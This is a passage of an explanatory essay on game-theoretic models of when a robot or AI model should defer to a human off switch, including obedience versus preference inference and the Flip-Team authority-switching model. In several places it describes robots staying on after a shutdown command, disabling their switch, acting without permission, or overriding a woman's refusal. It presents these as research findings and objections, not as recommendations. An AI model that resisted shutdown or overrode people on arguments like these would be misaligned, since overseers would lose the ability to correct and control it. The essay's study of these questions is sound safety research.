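Acting is worth 2, so the robot should defer only if *e* is below 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. When good and bad actions have equal stakes, the robot should defer to anyone who errs less often than it does, so a robot that is 95 percent sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 5 percent of the time. This is the expected-cost rule with no cost of switching.

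Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear job and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a formula that allows for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. If the person blocks a good action with probability *b* and misses a bad one with probability *m*, deferring in the example is worth

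6(1 − *b*) − 4*m*.

An operator who approves everything has *b* = 0 and *m* = 1, which gives 2, the same as if the robot had acted alone. The robot has no reason to bypass this operator, but the operator doesn't protect anyone either. A nervous operator who blocks half of the good actions and every bad one gives 3, so asking is still better than acting alone.

In the original paper's model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that they allow an action is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where *U* is what the action is worth and a larger *β* means a worse judge. With *β* = 5, they err 12 percent of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, and 45 percent of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. This is reasonable for someone who has time to think harder about important decisions. It fits less well when the person has a poor view or is asked a confusing question. In the Austin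 school bus case, the person gave the wrong answer when a great deal was at stake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that making it too unsure did more damage when it had more actions to choose from. Suppose a robot is right 95 percent of the time, its designers make it estimate 60 percent, and the person errs 20 percent of the time. The robot defers and gets 7.5 on average, when acting alone would have been worth 9. Overconfidence also lowers the result. With the same person, a robot that is right 60 percent of the time but estimates 95 percent acts alone and gets 2 on average, when deferring would have been worth 4.

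### Obeying orders or inferring what people want

A robot that works with someone for months can learn from their orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does what best fits that estimate.

In the model, each action has features, such as the length and price of a route. The person's preferences are weights on those features, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives an order that doesn't fit them.

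If a robot's model of the person is right, the best robot that infers what the person wants does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. The two are equally good only if the person never makes a mistake. A single order is unreliable evidence of how the person weighs different goals, but the robot can learn those weights from a long series of orders, and eventually it follows an order only when it is the best option. The advantage of inferring over obeying is larger when the person gives worse orders, though the robot also learns more slowly from them.

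A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose three walking routes take 10, 15 and 20 minutes, and only the 15-minute route has no steps. A person who uses a wheelchair orders the robot to take that route, but the robot's model includes only the length of the walk. In that model, someone who likes short walks should choose 10 minutes and someone who likes long ones should choose 20, so no preference explains the order. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and takes the 10-minute route.

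In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person obeyed too little, and some did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Milli and colleagues call this "rebellion regret". Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to at first, but eventually reached the best possible performance. Including too many features is therefore much safer than including too few. The control switcher in the Birmingham experiments similarly could not represent an operator's wish to stop and read a sign.

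Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether the preferences it infers from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If the check fails too often, the robot's model is probably missing a feature, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulation, the test helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

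The test works because these robots estimate the person's preferences by maximum likelihood, which means they pick the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot follows the first order it receives whenever some preference could justify it, and its choices don't change if the designers misjudge how often the person errs. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property, so the approximation may work better in practice.

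Still, the test can fail to detect a missing feature. If the 20-minute route had been the only one without steps, the robot would have concluded that the person likes long walks. The order would have passed the test, and the next day the robot might have chosen another long route that had steps. The experiments also used only simulated people, whose mistakes followed a formula. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, which seems right when nobody knows which features are missing.

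### When each side knows something different

In the off-switch game the person knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

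| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. So even an assistant with the same goal as a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without permission.

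If one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make the decision. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In another example, the person at first knows only whether the version starts with 1 or 2, and the assistant always asks. When the person can also distinguish 1.0 from 1.1, the assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. The person can't see which type it is, so they have to give the same answer for both types of a given version, and the answers that are right for one type are now wrong for the other.

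The assistant acts alone only when this gives the person a higher payoff on average, but Garber and colleagues argue that this may still be a problem, because the payoffs may leave out some of what the person cares about. For example, someone might accept a slightly lower average payoff in return for a promise that nothing will run without permission.

Better communication can also remove the conflict. If the assistant states in its request which version the code is for, the person can approve exactly the right cases, and the average rises to 2. But the message has to be complete, since Garber and colleagues prove that a channel that carries more information, but not all of it, can make the assistant ask less often. A robot that needs permission should send its evidence with its question.

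### Other objections and the replies to them

**The robot's beliefs may be wrong.** Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that a robot should accept correction even when its code contains errors. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with them. If a programming error makes the robot certain that an action is good, it loses its reason to defer just when people most need the switch. According to *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carey would prefer a shutdown system that depends only on one small, verified module. This approach is more cautious, though Carey also describes difficulties with simple ways of building it.

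**The robot may not value a person's answer, or may mishear it.** Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that some reasonable decision rules give extra weight to the worst case. A robot that follows such a rule may avoid asking because the answer could mislead it. A referee replied that designers could choose not to build such robots. Neth accepts this as reasonable but thinks it has a drawback, because many people are cautious in this way and may want their robots to be too.

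Mishearing is a more practical problem. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 40.5 if Rob hears the answer correctly. If Rob mistakes "yes" for "no" or the reverse 1.3 percent of the time, asking becomes the worse choice. At that error rate, booking would have a positive expected value even after Rob heard "no". A clear confirmation step or a physical switch that doesn't depend on speech recognition would help.

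**A robot may ignore a shutdown command if it expects later chances to be useful.** Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, describe a game with 100 rounds. If the person rejects the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down, the robot still has 99 rounds in which it might find something useful to do. It therefore stays on, does nothing for a round, and then proposes something else. They suggest letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down". A person who wants a different proposal can then say "wait", so "shut down" means that no available action is worth taking.

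**Asking takes effort.** A household robot that asks before it picks up each mug is safe but almost useless. In the worked example with *e* = 0.1, deferring is worth 5 and acting is worth 2, so the robot should act without asking when the effort of a question outweighs the difference of 3. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the related problem of how to use limited human oversight.

Asking about smaller steps makes each question easier to answer but requires more questions. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's article objected that small steps aren't always easy to judge, since nobody can tell whether a single bit sent over the internet is safe. The author who replied agreed and called the choice of scale an unsolved problem. The commenter also thought that human mistakes matter less than a robot's wrong model of them, because a robot that knew exactly how a person errs could correct for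 the errors. The author agreed that wrong models are a severe problem, and favoured methods that still work when the model is wrong.

**The robot may have other ways to learn.** It could disable its switch, find out elsewhere whether the action is good, and then decide. A robot that can look up a person's preferences needs that person less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which the game does not address, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts it as a further condition on the result.

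**The robot may have the wrong goal.** *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the theorem applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve the person, and such a machine is hard to build. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts updates to it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot safety values that are separate from its task and ranks them by priority. The robot then has a reason to accept shutdown even if it is certain about what people want.

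*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether robots that would each defer to a person when alone still do so when other robots are present. If each robot expects the other to act without permission, it may lose out by waiting, so both may stop asking.

### Flip-Team: will the person step in?

The off-switch game assumes that the person answers, but someone supervising a robot may not step in. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) includes this possibility in a model called Flip-Team. An earlier version, *Flip Co-op* (2025), also covered people and robots whose goals partly differ.

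In Flip-Team, either the person or the robot controls the machine at any given time, and both try to minimize the total cost. When the robot is in control, the person can do nothing or try to override it, and the robot can do nothing or ask the person to take over. An override that the robot hasn't requested succeeds with probability *p*, and one that it has requested always succeeds.

Suppose that leaving the robot in control will cost 6 more than human control. Switching costs the person 2, for example in attention, and a request costs the robot 5. If the future cost of human control is set at 0, the four combinations cost:

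| | Robot does nothing | Robot asks the person to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Person does nothing | 6 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Person overrides | 6(1 − *p*) + 2 = 8 − 6*p* | 0 + 2 + 5 = 7 |

The team should choose the option with the lowest cost. An agreed handover costs 7, so it is never better than leaving the robot in control, which costs 6. An override costs 8 − 6*p*, so it is better than leaving the robot in control when *p* exceeds one third. In general, an override is better than doing nothing when *p* times the advantage of human control exceeds the person's switching cost.

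The conditions printed in the paper's first theorem don't always match its table. With these numbers, an agreed handover meets the conditions for the best choice whenever *p* is below one sixth, although it costs 7 and doing nothing costs 6. The error comes from the proof in the companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), which includes no comparison between an agreed handover and leaving the robot in control. The second theorem gives a minimum *p* of 2/(2 + 5), or about 0.29, below which an override can't be the best choice, whatever the advantage of human control. A value above that minimum doesn't guarantee that an override is best, and in this example *p* has to reach one third.

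When *p* is 0.2, the robot keeps control even though the person would do much better. Designers could try to raise *p* by making the operator more alert, but reducing the robot's penalty for making a request is more reliable. If that penalty were 1 instead of 5, the total penalty for an agreed handover would be 3. This is lower than the penalty for leaving the robot in control, however inattentive the person is, at least in a model where a person who agrees to take over always does.

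### What *p* measures

The two papers define *p* differently. In the main paper, it is the chance that a person uses the right to override. Banik and Hovakimyan say this chance depends on trust and workload. In the companion paper, *p* is the chance that an attempted override succeeds.

The table fits the second definition, because the person pays the switching cost of 2 even when the robot stays in control. This makes sense for an attempt that fails, as the 737 MAX pilots' attempts did. But someone who never tries to take over doesn't have to pay the cost of taking over. If *p* is the chance of trying, and every attempt works, the average cost is

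2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 4*p*.

This is below 6 for any *p* above zero, so the threshold of one third disappears. The difference also matters for measuring *p*. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating it from how often people choose to intervene, which wouldn't show how often their attempts work.

### The quadrotor simulation

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the main model on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target height within three seconds. The "human" was a second control program that corrected errors faster at a higher cost. They set *p* by hand at 0.3 early in the descent, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end. These are the results over 1,000 random starting positions:

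| Strategy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 |
| Human program always in control | 43.2 |
| Robot always in control | 45.6 |
| Switch when the error passes a fixed limit | 55.3 |

Flip-Team had a 6 percent lower cost than constant human control and an 11 percent lower cost than constant robot control, switching about twice per run. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35 and 47 percent, which don't match these results. The paper also reports that overrides were the best choice early in the descent, when *p* was 0.3, but its second theorem rules them out when *p* is below 0.6 for the costs used.

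The most useful finding is that the fixed limit did poorly, which suggests that switching whenever performance drops can be worse than never switching. But this was one limit on one simple task, and a better-chosen limit might have done well. In the companion paper's simulation of a car keeping to its lane, Flip-Team reduced the worst-case cost by almost 19 percent compared with constant robot control but by only about 1 percent compared with constant human control, so most of the benefit came from using the better driver.

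No real operator took part in either test, and Banik and Hovakimyan leave calibrating *p* on real people to future work. Until someone does this, the figure of one third is correct for an invented example, but a designer could not build it into a drone.

### A shared goal, known error rates and a single scale

Once the numbers are fixed, these models identify the choice with the best average result. They show that "always obey" and "never obey" are both wrong as general rules, and that a robot's certainty is a concern if its designers rely on its uncertainty to keep the off switch working. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the goal and the numbers.

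The main results all assume that the robot and the person share a goal. A commercial robot's goal comes from a company, which may value fewer interruptions or faster trips more than its users do. These models also contain no bystanders, so a model of the delivery robot on Forbes Avenue would leave out the wheelchair user.

Error rates are hard to establish when errors are rare. To be 95 percent confident that a remote helper is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, a company would need about 300 answers without a mistake. Those answers would also have to come from situations similar to the one the helper faces next, because a helper who is reliable about blocked lanes on a clear afternoon may be much less reliable about a school bus at sunrise.

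The models also measure every harm on a single scale. Suppose the robot in the care example estimates a 0.6 probability that the tablet is worth +10 and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10, and estimates that the woman misjudges such things half the time. Deferring to her then has an expected value of 1, and acting has an expected value of 2, so under the formula the robot should override her. The decision is still hers to make, even though the arithmetic is correct.

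Giving her refusal absolute priority would prevent this, but a car that gave every passenger's "stop" the same priority would also obey a toddler being driven to preschool. Someone still has to decide whose refusal counts, because these models can't determine it.
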